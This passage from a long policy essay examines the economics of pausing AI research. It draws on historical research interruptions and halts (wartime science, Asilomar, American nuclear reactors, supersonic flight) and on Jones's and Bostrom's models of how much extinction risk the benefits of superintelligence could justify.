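Japanese cities caught up fully after the war, but only relative to one another. If the war had made every city a tenth smaller for good, each would still have had its old share of the population, and Davis and Weinstein would still have found a complete recovery.

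Whole countries also recovered quickly. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that income per person grew by about 4% a year in Western Europe and 8% in Japan between 1950 and 1973, compared with about 2.5% in the United States. Japan's income per person had been about two fifths of the American level just before the war. It rose from about a fifth in 1950 to about two thirds in 1973, so Japan ended up richer than it would have been if its prewar growth had continued.

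Japan's prewar trend is probably the wrong baseline for judging whether it made up the growth it lost to the Second World War, although by that measure it appears to have more than caught up. Japan was already well behind the United States in 1940 and had much to copy. Without the war, it might have started copying on a large scale sooner and become rich earlier.

### Why followers catch up faster than leaders

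A country behind the technological frontier can grow quickly by adopting what others have invented. Sony, for example, licensed the transistor from its American developers and was selling transistor radios by 1955. If the Americans had invented the transistor five years later, Sony would have had to wait or invent it itself.

Suppose technology in the leading country improves by 2% a year, and a follower closes 4% of the gap between them each year. A war that leaves the follower 30% further behind is a disaster at first, but after 40 years about four fifths of the extra gap has closed. If the leader instead loses a year of research, the follower is catching up with technology that is 2% worse than it would have been. Copying cannot make up that difference, so someone has to do the missing research. How soon they do it depends on φ.

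The postwar recoveries are evidence that countries behind the technological leaders can catch up fully, but they are poor evidence about delays that hold back the leaders too. If every country paused AI research, none could make up the lost time by copying another.

### When scientists lost contact

The First World War interrupted research at the frontier. From 1914, scientists in the Allied countries and in the Central Powers (Germany, Austria-Hungary and their partners) lost much of their access to each other's work. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s still about 100.

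Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used this break to study how losing access to the best new research affects scientists. They followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. American biochemists lost more than American biologists when contact broke down, because they had relied heavily on German discoveries while the biologists had relied mostly on American ones. Across the five sciences studied, the share of citations to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to research from home.

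After 1914, American biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had followed the same trend as biologists'. Scientists in fields that had relied on enemy research also almost stopped producing work that led to a Nobel Prize nomination. Such work was already rare, at about one paper a year per thousand scientists.

To trace the effect on technology, Iaria and his colleagues searched 2.5 million American patents for words that scientists had introduced in the titles of their papers. For example, a physicist introduced "magnetron" in 1923. The word later appeared in 997 patents, and the device became important in radar and microwave ovens. Scientists who had relied on research from the enemy camp introduced fewer words that appeared in patents 15 to 30 years later.

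By 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as fast as before the war, but the affected scientists' relative output had not recovered by 1930. Since papers add to knowledge, a group whose annual output stays a third lower falls further behind every year. At least until 1930, the result for these scientists looks like the worst of the four outcomes, a lower growth rate.

This does not show that science as a whole stayed on that path. Iaria and his colleagues compared groups of scientists, and their method removes anything that affected all scientists equally, so it cannot measure the world's total loss. They also followed only people who had a university post by 1914. Their figures therefore leave out younger scientists who started after contact resumed and may have made up some of the loss.

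Waldinger compared German university departments that lost buildings to Allied bombing with departments whose Jewish scientists the Nazis dismissed. The bombed departments recovered, but those that lost scientists produced less for decades. A pause in research may therefore do more lasting harm if it drives researchers away than if it leaves laboratories idle.

### A wartime push and a peacetime retreat

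If a temporary interruption can do lasting harm, a temporary increase in research might have lasting benefits. During the Second World War, the US government spent the equivalent of $7.4 billion in 2020 money on a research programme in weapons, optics, chemistry, medicine and other fields, according to Axios' *The long-term gains of Big Science* (2020). The government signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities.

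*America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) matched these government research contracts with patents and county employment. The research led to clusters of technology companies across the country, with more new businesses and jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. American innovation as a whole also shifted permanently towards the technologies the government had funded.

This is a level effect in the other direction, a permanent gain from a few years of extra research. But some of the local gain may have been a loss to other places, since an engineer who moves to a cluster leaves a job elsewhere. The push also effectively continued after 1945. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) describes the US Department of Defense as one of the country's largest funders of university research from then until 1970.

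By the mid-1970s the department had cut this funding by nearly two thirds, and it never fully restored it. American universities then employed fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Young scientists with military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry. Some of them then patented more, but overall the cuts seem to have reduced science-based innovation in the related technologies, and the United States lost some of its lead in those fields.

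Because the funding never fully recovered, this episode resembles a lasting reduction in research more than a pause. The findings of Gross and his colleagues fit either a permanently lower level of technology or permanently slower growth.

The harm also took time to appear. In the technologies most exposed to the cuts, defence patents that drew on science increased at first and declined later. Someone who studied the cuts after a few years might have concluded that they were good for innovation.

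### The pandemic and the American cuts of 2025

The same delay makes it hard to tell how much research the COVID-19 pandemic prevented. Universities closed many of their laboratories in 2020. Yet Rusti, Ahrabian and colleagues (2025), in *Surprising resilience of scientific publication during a global pandemic*, found that publications surged that year among researchers at the 1,000 universities that had been most productive before 2020. Publications were back on their earlier path by late 2022, so by this measure science did not fall behind.

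But many of the papers from 2020 reported work done before the laboratories closed, so new projects are a better guide to what came later. Northwestern University's *Pandemic's Effect on Scientists May Be Long Lasting, Study Finds* (2021) reports that scientists who did no research on COVID-19 started 36% fewer projects in 2020 than in 2019. Unless they later made up the difference, they lost about four months' worth of new projects.

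*The long shadow of COVID-19* (2025), which covers 14 highly productive countries, describes a decline in publications after the surge, even outside medicine and the life sciences. It suggests that researchers used the lockdowns to write up old ideas and then ran short of new ones, though this remains a guess. The data do not yet extend far enough to show whether the decline is temporary or the start of a lasting loss.

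Between February and August 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most academic medical research in the United States, ended 2,291 grants and froze 1,534 more, according to CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts* (2026). Congress largely rejected the cuts to science the president proposed for 2026, the Brennan Center reports, but he has again proposed cuts for 2027, including a 55% cut to the National Science Foundation. It is therefore unclear whether the cuts will be temporary or permanent.

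So far the measured effects are mostly on people's plans. Shortly after the cuts began, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, surveyed 916 PhD students and postdoctoral researchers in biomedicine. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academic research, 22 percentage points fewer than had felt that way six months earlier. The share who expected to stay in the United States fell by 21 points. Not all of those with doubts will leave, and some who do will do useful research in companies or abroad. If many give up research altogether, Waldinger's findings suggest that restoring the funding would not quickly restore research output.

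There is little evidence on research output. *Science under Threat?* (2026), a study of economics papers, finds that American economists' output was flat or falling relative to that of economists in other countries. A comparison within the United States found no statistically significant change. Economists can often finish a paper without a grant or a laboratory, so their output may not reflect what has happened in biology.

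For some researchers the loss is already permanent. Sean Eddy, a computational biologist at Harvard, estimates that losing his funding set his laboratory back by ten years. He is 60 and had planned to work for about another decade. "For someone of my career stage, this is probably not recoverable," he said in Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026). He hopes that a younger scientist will take over the laboratory and continue his work. If one does, biology may recover most of what it lost.

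### Why none of this matches a worldwide slowdown

None of these studies covers a deliberate worldwide slowdown of one technology. In every case, some people or places carried on largely as before, and most of the studies rely on comparing them with those that were disrupted. Iaria and his colleagues could measure the war's effect on American biochemists because it affected American biologists less. If every country slowed AI, economists would have no unaffected country for comparison and would have to guess how AI would otherwise have developed, as Wesseler and Zilberman had to guess when Golden Rice would have been ready.

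The wars that interrupted research also killed people and destroyed homes, and the banking crises put people in every industry out of work. A slowdown in one technology would leave the rest of the economy running, and some of the technology's researchers would move to other fields and make discoveries there. Economists would have to subtract the value of that work from the loss caused by the slowdown.

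Governments could also design a slowdown so that it does less lasting damage. They could pay AI researchers to work on safety or on medical uses of existing models, and let them keep sharing their results. The evidence from German universities and from the cuts of the 1970s suggests that researchers make up lost time more easily if they stay in their field. A long pause with no promised end would probably drive many AI researchers out of the field.

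AI research differs from earlier research because AI models now do some of the work. A company can store a model for ten years without it becoming less capable, while a scientist who leaves the laboratory for that long loses touch with the subject. But the company would still lack the stronger models it would have trained in those years, and after a worldwide pause no other country would have them either.

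## Whether a temporary halt can become permanent

A pause is a delay only if it ends. If it never ends, later generations also go without the technology, so the harm includes a loss of options as well as the irrecoverable loss to particular people. A permanent pause is irreversible in the same way as extinction, but the loss is smaller because people living under a permanent ban on AI would keep their other choices.

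Even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent can determine whether it is worthwhile. Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 10% risk of extinction and a pause would lower this to 5%. For someone who thinks a future without superintelligence is worth almost nothing compared with a future with it, the pause is a mistake if it has more than about a 5% chance of never ending (1 − 0.90 ÷ 0.95). If the future without it is worth half as much, the threshold rises to about 11%.

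A halt can also last long enough to be effectively permanent for the people alive when it began. If a halted technology has a 2% chance of restarting in any year, the halt would last 50 years on average, and more than a third of such halts would last longer than that. Most people who were adults when the halt began would never get the technology, even though society eventually would.

### How a pause might harden into a ban

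Bostrom worries that a brief moratorium on AI might turn into "a de facto permaban", or that governments might keep extending it without ever declaring it permanent. One possible cause is *hyperbolic discounting*, the tendency to discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future. His example is a swimmer who has decided to swim but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be about 50% a minute to explain the hesitation.

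In a simple version of hyperbolic discounting, something *t* years away counts for 1 ÷ (1 + *t*) of its full value. Suppose a government sees launching superintelligence as an immediate loss of 10, because of the risk, followed a year later by benefits worth 15. Today the loss counts in full and the benefits count for only 7.5, so the government waits. But a launch in five years looks worthwhile, because today that loss counts for 1.7 and the benefits for 2.1. The government sincerely plans to launch then, but when the five years are up, it faces the first calculation again and postpones the launch.

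Bostrom adds that leaders with consistent preferences could also keep postponing indefinitely. If each generation of leaders is healthy enough to gain from waiting a few more decades, each may have its own good reasons to wait. The old and the sick, who lose most by waiting, would never get to decide. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body that controls the timing.

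American law on editing human embryos comes close to this pattern. In 2015 Congress forbade the FDA to consider any trial that would start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. The ban is a clause in a one-year spending law, so it expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed it year after year, and the halt has lasted long past its original end date. But many scientists think the technique is still too dangerous, so Congress may have been right to renew the ban each time.

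The risk that a pause becomes permanent also depends on who imposes it. If the leading AI developer stops to take extra precautions, its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, and Bostrom thinks this is especially likely if it comes from a popular movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful. He sees the greatest risk in a strictly enforced worldwide ban, because nobody could continue the work.

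Some supporters of a pause want one that can last. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes plans for a worldwide pause "hopefully lasting decades". Under these plans, researchers would use the time to work on making AI safe or on raising human intelligence, or governments would "fortify" the pause so it could continue indefinitely.

### Whether investors would come back

A pause might also outlast its purpose because nobody will fund a restart. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that two forces drive AI: Moore's law (the long-run tendency of chips to become cheaper and more powerful) and the rapid growth of investment. Investment depends on momentum, the cost of borrowing and the mood of the markets, so it would be hard to restart once it stopped. A pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long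 slump in funding and interest, with only Moore's law left to drive progress. In wolajacy's view, never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and now may be the best chance to develop it.

Suppose that computing power per dollar doubles every two years and spending doubles every year. The computing power that developers can buy then rises a thousandfold in just under seven years. If spending stops growing, the same rise takes 20 years, a delay of about 13 years, which is long but not permanent. Some of that slowdown would come even without a pause, because no industry can double its spending every year for long.

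AI has been through two winters, which began in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, and funding eventually recovered from both. Both came after systems did less than their makers had promised. After a pause, investors would know that the technology worked, which should make them quicker to return, but they would also know that governments could stop it again.

About three weeks before wolajacy's essay, Katja Grace argued in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that a halt to AI would be unlikely to last for an extremely long time. If the technology is so valuable, she writes, people will not forget about it and can decide later whether to resume. She compares those who fear a permanent halt to someone on fire who doesn't want anyone to put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. In her view, those who fear a permanent halt accept huge risks to keep power in the hands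 of the present generation, as if later generations were much less able to choose.

She is right that if later generations are free to resume and prefer not to, they still have the option. But people can neglect a valuable discovery even when they are free to use it. An earlier essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Grace used this to show that economic pressure to develop technology is weaker than people think. If so, the pressure to resume after a pause may be weaker too.

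### Seven months without some gene-splicing experiments

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked their colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared that human gut bacteria might acquire antibiotic resistance, a gene for a toxin or DNA from a cancer virus, and then escape from the laboratory. Their letter also called for an international meeting early the next year.

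About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA work could resume, with stricter containment for the riskier experiments, which ended a voluntary pause of about seven months. The US government issued rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years as no harm appeared.

A local ban also ended quickly. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for three months. The council extended the ban, then lifted it in February 1977 after a panel of residents recommended allowing the work under safeguards.

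The pause probably did little harm. Scientists at Genentech and the City of Hope medical centre got bacteria to make human insulin in 1978, and the FDA approved it in 1982. Until then most diabetics could use insulin from pigs and cattle. A delay may have mattered more for growth hormone, which doctors used to extract from the glands of dead people. Some batches carried a fatal brain disease and infected more than 200 patients, and Genentech's safer version reached the American market only in 1985. If the pause delayed that version at all, some patients may have died because of the delay.

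The scientists who called the pause were eager to get back to work and had asked for a meeting to settle how to do so. They could also answer many of their questions fairly quickly in the laboratory, which may not be true of AI.

### Thirty-five years without a new American reactor

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody directly, but federal regulators stopped granting full operating licences for more than a year. The official pause ended, but no reactor begun in the United States between 1978 and 2013 was ever finished.

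No national law forbade building new reactors in the United States, and the collapse in orders had begun before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. American utilities eventually cancelled more than 100 reactors, including every one they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and construction costs were rising. The accident made this worse. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that American reactors completed after it typically cost almost three times as much as earlier ones and took about twice as long to build.

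In 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. About 30 people died within months, and a group of United Nations agencies and governments later estimated that the radiation would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people. Italians voted against nuclear power the next year, and Italy had closed all its reactors by 1990. Worldwide, construction began on around 30 reactors a year in the 1970s but only a few a year in the 1990s.

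The death toll from burning fossil fuels instead of building reactors depends on the fuel. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that coal power in Europe killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours), mostly through air pollution, while gas killed about three. A large reactor can produce about eight terawatt-hours a year, so it saves about 200 lives a year if it replaces coal and 24 if it replaces gas. Over 30 years, a hundred more reactors would have saved about 600,000 lives by replacing coal or 72,000 by replacing gas. A reactor that utilities cancelled because customers didn't need the electricity might not have replaced any coal or gas.

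*Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (Lang, 2017) gives a much higher figure of up to 9.5 million deaths worldwide. Lang assumes that reactors would have kept spreading at their early pace while experience made them cheaper. But he finds that this early progress reversed around 1970, so the two accidents can explain only part of the loss.

Restarting proved difficult. In 2012 regulators approved two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, but American companies and their suppliers had little recent experience of building one. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. The owners of a similar project in South Carolina gave up in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. China had four reactors of the same American design running by early 2019. Foreign companies had kept building reactors, but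 American companies still had to pay to relearn how.

Demand for nuclear power has since revived. In 2023 more than 20 countries pledged to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed in 2019 because it was losing money, but in 2024 its owner agreed to restart it and sell the electricity to Microsoft for its data centres.

Grace could fairly point out that Americans never forgot the value of nuclear power. But the revival came after 35 years, which is most of an adult life, and too late to help the people who died from air pollution in that time.

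### Supersonic flight over land

In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. Aircraft flying that fast create shock waves that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), officials banned the speed rather than the boom itself because researchers could not say how strong a boom people would accept, and the technology to monitor and control booms was limited. Officials already thought that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground.

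But a company that built such an aircraft could not have sold it for ordinary flights over American land, because special permission covers only purposes such as research and testing. The aviation agency began work on noise rules for future supersonic aircraft in 1986, proposed limits in 1990, and withdrew them in 1994 to do more research. Those rules concerned take-off and landing, and the speed ban remained.

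In January 2025, Boom Supersonic flew a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground. That June, President Trump ordered the FAA to take steps to repeal its ban on civil supersonic flight over land within 180 days, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports. The agency formally proposed the repeal only in 2026. Its proposal would limit the pressure of a boom at ground level to 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner. The FAA aims to finish this rule and a second one on noise by mid-2027, which would be 54 years after the ban began.

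Because of the 1973 American ban on civil supersonic flight over land, travellers have lost time and companies have lost a chance to develop better aircraft, but it is hard to say how large these losses are. Congress had already stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971. Concorde flew at full speed over the Atlantic from 1976 until 2003, yet only 14 entered airline service, because they burned a great deal of fuel and tickets were very expensive. But the ban closed most American domestic routes to supersonic flight, and a cheaper successor to Concorde might have found customers on them.

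### Why some halts end sooner

Grace's earlier essay lists many other valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons. One is vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. She writes that the FDA banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Most of the deaths are in poor countries, where patients can pay drug companies little, so few companies had much reason to push to end the ban.

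| Halt | How long it lasted | Plan for ending it | Where work could continue | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | 7 months | A meeting early the next year | Almost nowhere | Strong among scientists |
| Trials of strep A vaccines in the United States | About three decades | None | Other countries | Great need, little money |
| New American reactors | 35 years | None, as there was no national ban | France, South Korea, China and others | Weak until recently |
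| Supersonic flight over the United States | 53 years so far | None | Over the oceans | Weak until recently |

The shortest halt had both a plan for ending it and people who badly wanted it to end, so these cases can't show which mattered more. Competition from abroad seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Foreign companies built reactors throughout the American halt, and Concorde crossed the Atlantic for 27 years, but neither quickly ended the halts in the United States.

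A condition for ending a halt helps only if someone can meet it. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their most radioactive waste permanently. Almost fifty years later, nobody had met that condition. Wisconsin passed a similar law in 1983 and repealed it in 2016 without waiting for a national disposal site. No improvement in design could satisfy the supersonic ban, because officials had banned a speed instead of a level of noise.

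None of these halts has proved permanent, which supports Grace, but three of the four lasted for decades. There may also be permanently abandoned technologies that nobody thinks to list because nobody learned what they could have become.

### What this means for a pause in AI

AI has a great advantage over supersonic airliners because a huge number of people already use it and pay for it. A company that paused could still sell its existing models. Geoffrey Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) defends a plan in which a company stops training stronger models, moves the researchers to safety work and products, and resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause. This would preserve skills and income. But Irving notes that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and that companies are not used to doing this.

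Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and then negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

A worldwide pause that succeeds may be harder to end. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes "red-lighting" (halting all further progress) from "green-lighting" (approving the next step once it is safe enough). Countries can agree to stop without revealing much about how their models work. But an international body that approves new models has to evaluate them, which might require countries to share algorithms they want to keep secret. Negotiators may be tempted to agree on the halt and leave the restart until later. If they never settle it, the pause could become permanent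 without anyone intending it.

Carlsmith is more concerned that a pause would be hard to sustain. Governments can monitor large collections of chips more easily than research on algorithms, and better algorithms let developers do more with any chips that escape the ban. If algorithmic progress halves the computing power that a dangerous model requires each year, then after ten years the model requires about a thousandth as much, and a hidden data centre that was harmless at first may be large enough. Algorithmic progress also weakens wolajacy's argument, because AI could keep improving even if investment fell.

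Bostrom fears that chips and algorithms might improve so much during a pause that AI would advance explosively when the pause ended. This is unlikely to happen alongside a lasting slump, since companies that had lost their investors would not be stockpiling chips. Which danger is greater depends largely on what the pause covers. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban that includes the computing infrastructure for advanced AI and research on better algorithms. Such a ban would leave secret projects much less to build on, but the skills and factories needed for a restart might decay, as they did in the American nuclear industry. A pause that covered only the training of stronger models, and lapsed on a fixed date unless governments renewed it, would be easier to end but also easier to cheat on.

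## How much risk of extinction the benefits could justify

If a halt to AI were permanent, society would have to choose between building superintelligence at its present risk and never having it. People can usually wait and make a technology safer first, but considering a now-or-never choice shows how much risk of extinction the benefits might justify. Researchers' answers range from about 0.3% to 97%, largely because they count different things as the benefit. Extra wealth justifies little risk on most assumptions, while much longer lives could justify a great deal.

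### Wealth against survival

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a government that can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. The government should keep going as long as

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ annual risk

Americans value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 each per year, so the left side is about 6. The right side is 10% ÷ 1%, or 10, so the government should switch the AI on. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people value safety more as they get richer, so the left side rises, and the government should switch the AI off when that side reaches 10.

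How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With *logarithmic utility*, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. People must then become 55 times richer before the left side reaches 10, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. The chance that everyone dies in that time is 1 − exp(−0.01 × 40), or 33%.

If each doubling adds only half as much well-being as the one before, the government should switch the AI off after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. Jones made up the figure for annual risk, and the result is very sensitive to it. If the risk is 2% a year, the right side is only 5, and the government should never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility.

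Jones points out that poor people have more reason than rich people to risk extinction for faster growth. If each doubling of consumption adds half as much to well-being as the last, someone who consumes half the American average should accept an annual extinction risk of up to 4% in return for 10% growth. The limit is 1.7% for the average American and 0.8% for someone who consumes twice the average.

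On the same assumption, well-being has a ceiling. If death counts as 0, the average American is now at 6, and unlimited wealth would raise her only to 7. She should accept a risk of extinction of at most 1 − 6/7, or 14%, to reach 7 immediately instead of staying at 6 forever. Jones's own figure is 7%, because incomes would also grow without AI. In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) says that we don't need "a 4th flat screen TV or a 3rd iphone", but more years in which to enjoy what we have.

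### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones then supposes that AI brings cures as well as growth, cutting the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year and so raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In this version, all the risk of extinction comes when the government switches the AI on.

Someone who takes a risk *x* of dying at once to live for 200 years instead of 100 can expect (1 − *x*) × 200 years, which is more than 100 if *x* is below 50%. Jones also discounts the future by 1% a year, which has the same effect as adding one percentage point to the annual death rate. The 100 years then count as 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.01) = 50, and the 200 years as 1 ÷ (0.005 + 0.01) = 67. Ignoring any gain in wealth, the gamble breaks even at a risk of 1 − 50/67, or 25%.

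The table gives the highest risk of extinction that Jones's government would accept. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year.

| Well-being from each doubling of consumption | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as from the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half as much as from the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter as much as from the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

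Longer lives make such a difference because the gain and the risk both affect a person's chance of survival. Someone who would otherwise die of cancer has a reason to accept some risk of dying from AI if her total risk of death falls. In this model, the value of extra years also falls more slowly than the value of extra goods such as televisions.

If AI brings unlimited consumption but no cures, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% in the middle row, because there is more future to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to above 90%. Future generations would benefit from the cures too, and in a now-or-never choice they lose them for good if the government refuses. Part of the rise comes from faster population growth, since fewer people die while the birth rate stays the same. In a simpler example with a fixed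 number of births, Jones gets a limit of 50%. *Astronomical Waste* reaches the opposite conclusion about future people because Bostrom compares an early start with a late one, and people born after a delay still get the cures.

Jones concedes that the government in his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Each person has the same 10% chance of dying in both cases. But many people think extinction is much worse, and if they are right, all the figures in the table are too high.

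### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom leaves wealth out of his simplest comparison and counts only the years that people now alive can expect to live. Call this *L*₀ if nobody ever builds superintelligence and *L*₁ if somebody builds it and it goes well. If launching it has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) · *L*₁ > *L*₀, which is the same as *x* < 1 − *L*₀ ÷ *L*₁

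Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40 years, since people worldwide live to about 73 on average and the median age is a little over 30. If superintelligence permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, *L*₁ would be about 1,400 years and the cut-off would be 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, *L*₁ would be 60 and the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life also became twice as good, each year would count double and the cut-off would rise from 33% to 67%.

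These figures are averages over everyone alive. If the technology would add 20 years of life, a young person with 60 years left breaks even at a 25% risk of extinction, and an old person with eight years left breaks even at 71%.

Bostrom accepts that few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die now or live twice as long. In some of his models, the later years of a very long life therefore count for less, so that doubling a lifespan makes it about 1.7 times as valuable. The next table shows the formula's results with that change and a few others. Only the first row is Bostrom's own result.

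| Assumption | Cut-off if success means 1,400 years | Cut-off if success means 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 33% |
| Later years of a long life count for less | 93% | 26% |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 44% | 15% |
| Superintelligence that goes well has only a 10% chance of lengthening lives | 77% | 5% |
| A 3% discount rate and a 10% chance together | 7% | 2% |

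Bostrom's 97% therefore comes mostly from the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. He calls that life expectancy conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and suicides that kill healthy young people. But nobody has slowed human ageing by nearly that much, and a person can believe that superintelligence would be brilliant at medicine and still doubt that it would stop ageing. For someone who gives it a one-in-ten chance of stopping ageing and discounts the future at an ordinary rate, even a 10% risk of extinction is too high.

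The row with a 10% chance also applies to a world in which the treatment works but only a tenth of the population ever gets it, because average life expectancy is the same in both cases. But for the other nine tenths, any risk would be a loss with no benefit in return.

Other medical research could also weaken the case by raising *L*₀. If people could live for 700 years without superintelligence, the cut-off would fall from 97% to 50%. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would change the calculation a good deal, but thinks such a breakthrough is more likely if superintelligence is still decades away.

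Some people doubt that a life of 1,400 years is worth much more than one of 70. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. He suspects that people hold it because old age now brings pain, loneliness and failing health, which the treatment would remove. He also notes that old people value their lives highly even under present conditions. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most a month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that people of 80 want to live another year, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone would risk the next 40 years for a chance to live past 1,200.

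### A few very long lives

In a footnote, Bostrom says that *x* can also stand for the share of the population that dies. Critics attacked this interpretation. A treatment that killed 97 of every 100 people and let the other three live for 1,400 years would give an average of 42 years each. That is more than the 40 they would have without it, so the formula counts the treatment as an improvement, but hardly anyone would think it right to give it to everyone.

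Bostrom answered that the formula only shows when launching superintelligence would raise life expectancy, and that a risk can meet this condition and still be unacceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, even if the results were the same. The treatment also leaves a few people with nearly everything, and some people object to unequal outcomes.

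The first answer is right, so nobody should quote 97% as a risk Bostrom recommends. His second answer is less convincing. A developer who launches a system knowing that it will probably kill everyone is doing more than allowing progress to continue. As for inequality, the treatment leaves millions of survivors who could have children and rebuild, whereas the gamble on superintelligence would probably leave nobody. Anyone who cares even slightly whether humanity continues therefore has a reason to think the gamble is worse.

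Some outcomes may be worse than death, such as a small group using AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a failure harmed people as much as 1,400 good years would benefit them, the cut-off would drop from 97% to 49%. But Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate a higher chance of building one.

### Children, strangers and the rest of humanity

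Bostrom deliberately leaves future people out. He has said he does not hold this person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of the right view and is worth studying separately. He also observes that governments do far more for their present citizens than for people who might live thousands of years from now.

Bostrom's critics reply that people now alive care about more than their own lifespans, since they also want their children to do well and humanity to go on. Bostrom does discuss the wish for one's children to do well. A grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who are young enough to wait, but her grandchildren might want an earlier one for her sake. He thinks these preferences roughly cancel out.

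This does not work for the wish that humanity should continue, because extinction would defeat it and dying of old age does not. We can add that wish to the formula. Suppose a woman values humanity's survival as much as 40 extra years of her own life, and expects humanity to survive if nobody builds superintelligence. She should favour a launch only if

(1 − *x*) · (*L*₁ + 40) > *L*₀ + 40

With 1,400 years on offer, her cut-off is 94%, hardly lower than before. With 60 years on offer, it falls from 33% to 20%. If humanity's survival matters to her as much as 1,400 years of her own life, the cut-offs are 49% and 1.4%. A modest concern for the future therefore makes little difference to someone who expects to live for many centuries, and a strong concern makes a great difference to everyone. (If she thinks superintelligence would protect humanity from other dangers, her cut-offs rise again.)

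Olle Häggström thinks most people's preferences are nothing like the ones Bostrom assumes. He writes that an average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse she would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Häggström gives no survey to support this, and some people would refuse only because they don't believe the offer. But he says that if people understand the offer and still refuse, it would be paternalistic to launch superintelligence for their own good.

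Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. The heart patient in Bostrom's comparison can refuse the operation. Häggström admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a total ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority instead. This would still be a weaker safeguard than the patient has, because if 60% voted for the operation, the other 40% would have to undergo it too. And if 60% voted against it, people about to die would lose their only chance of treatment.

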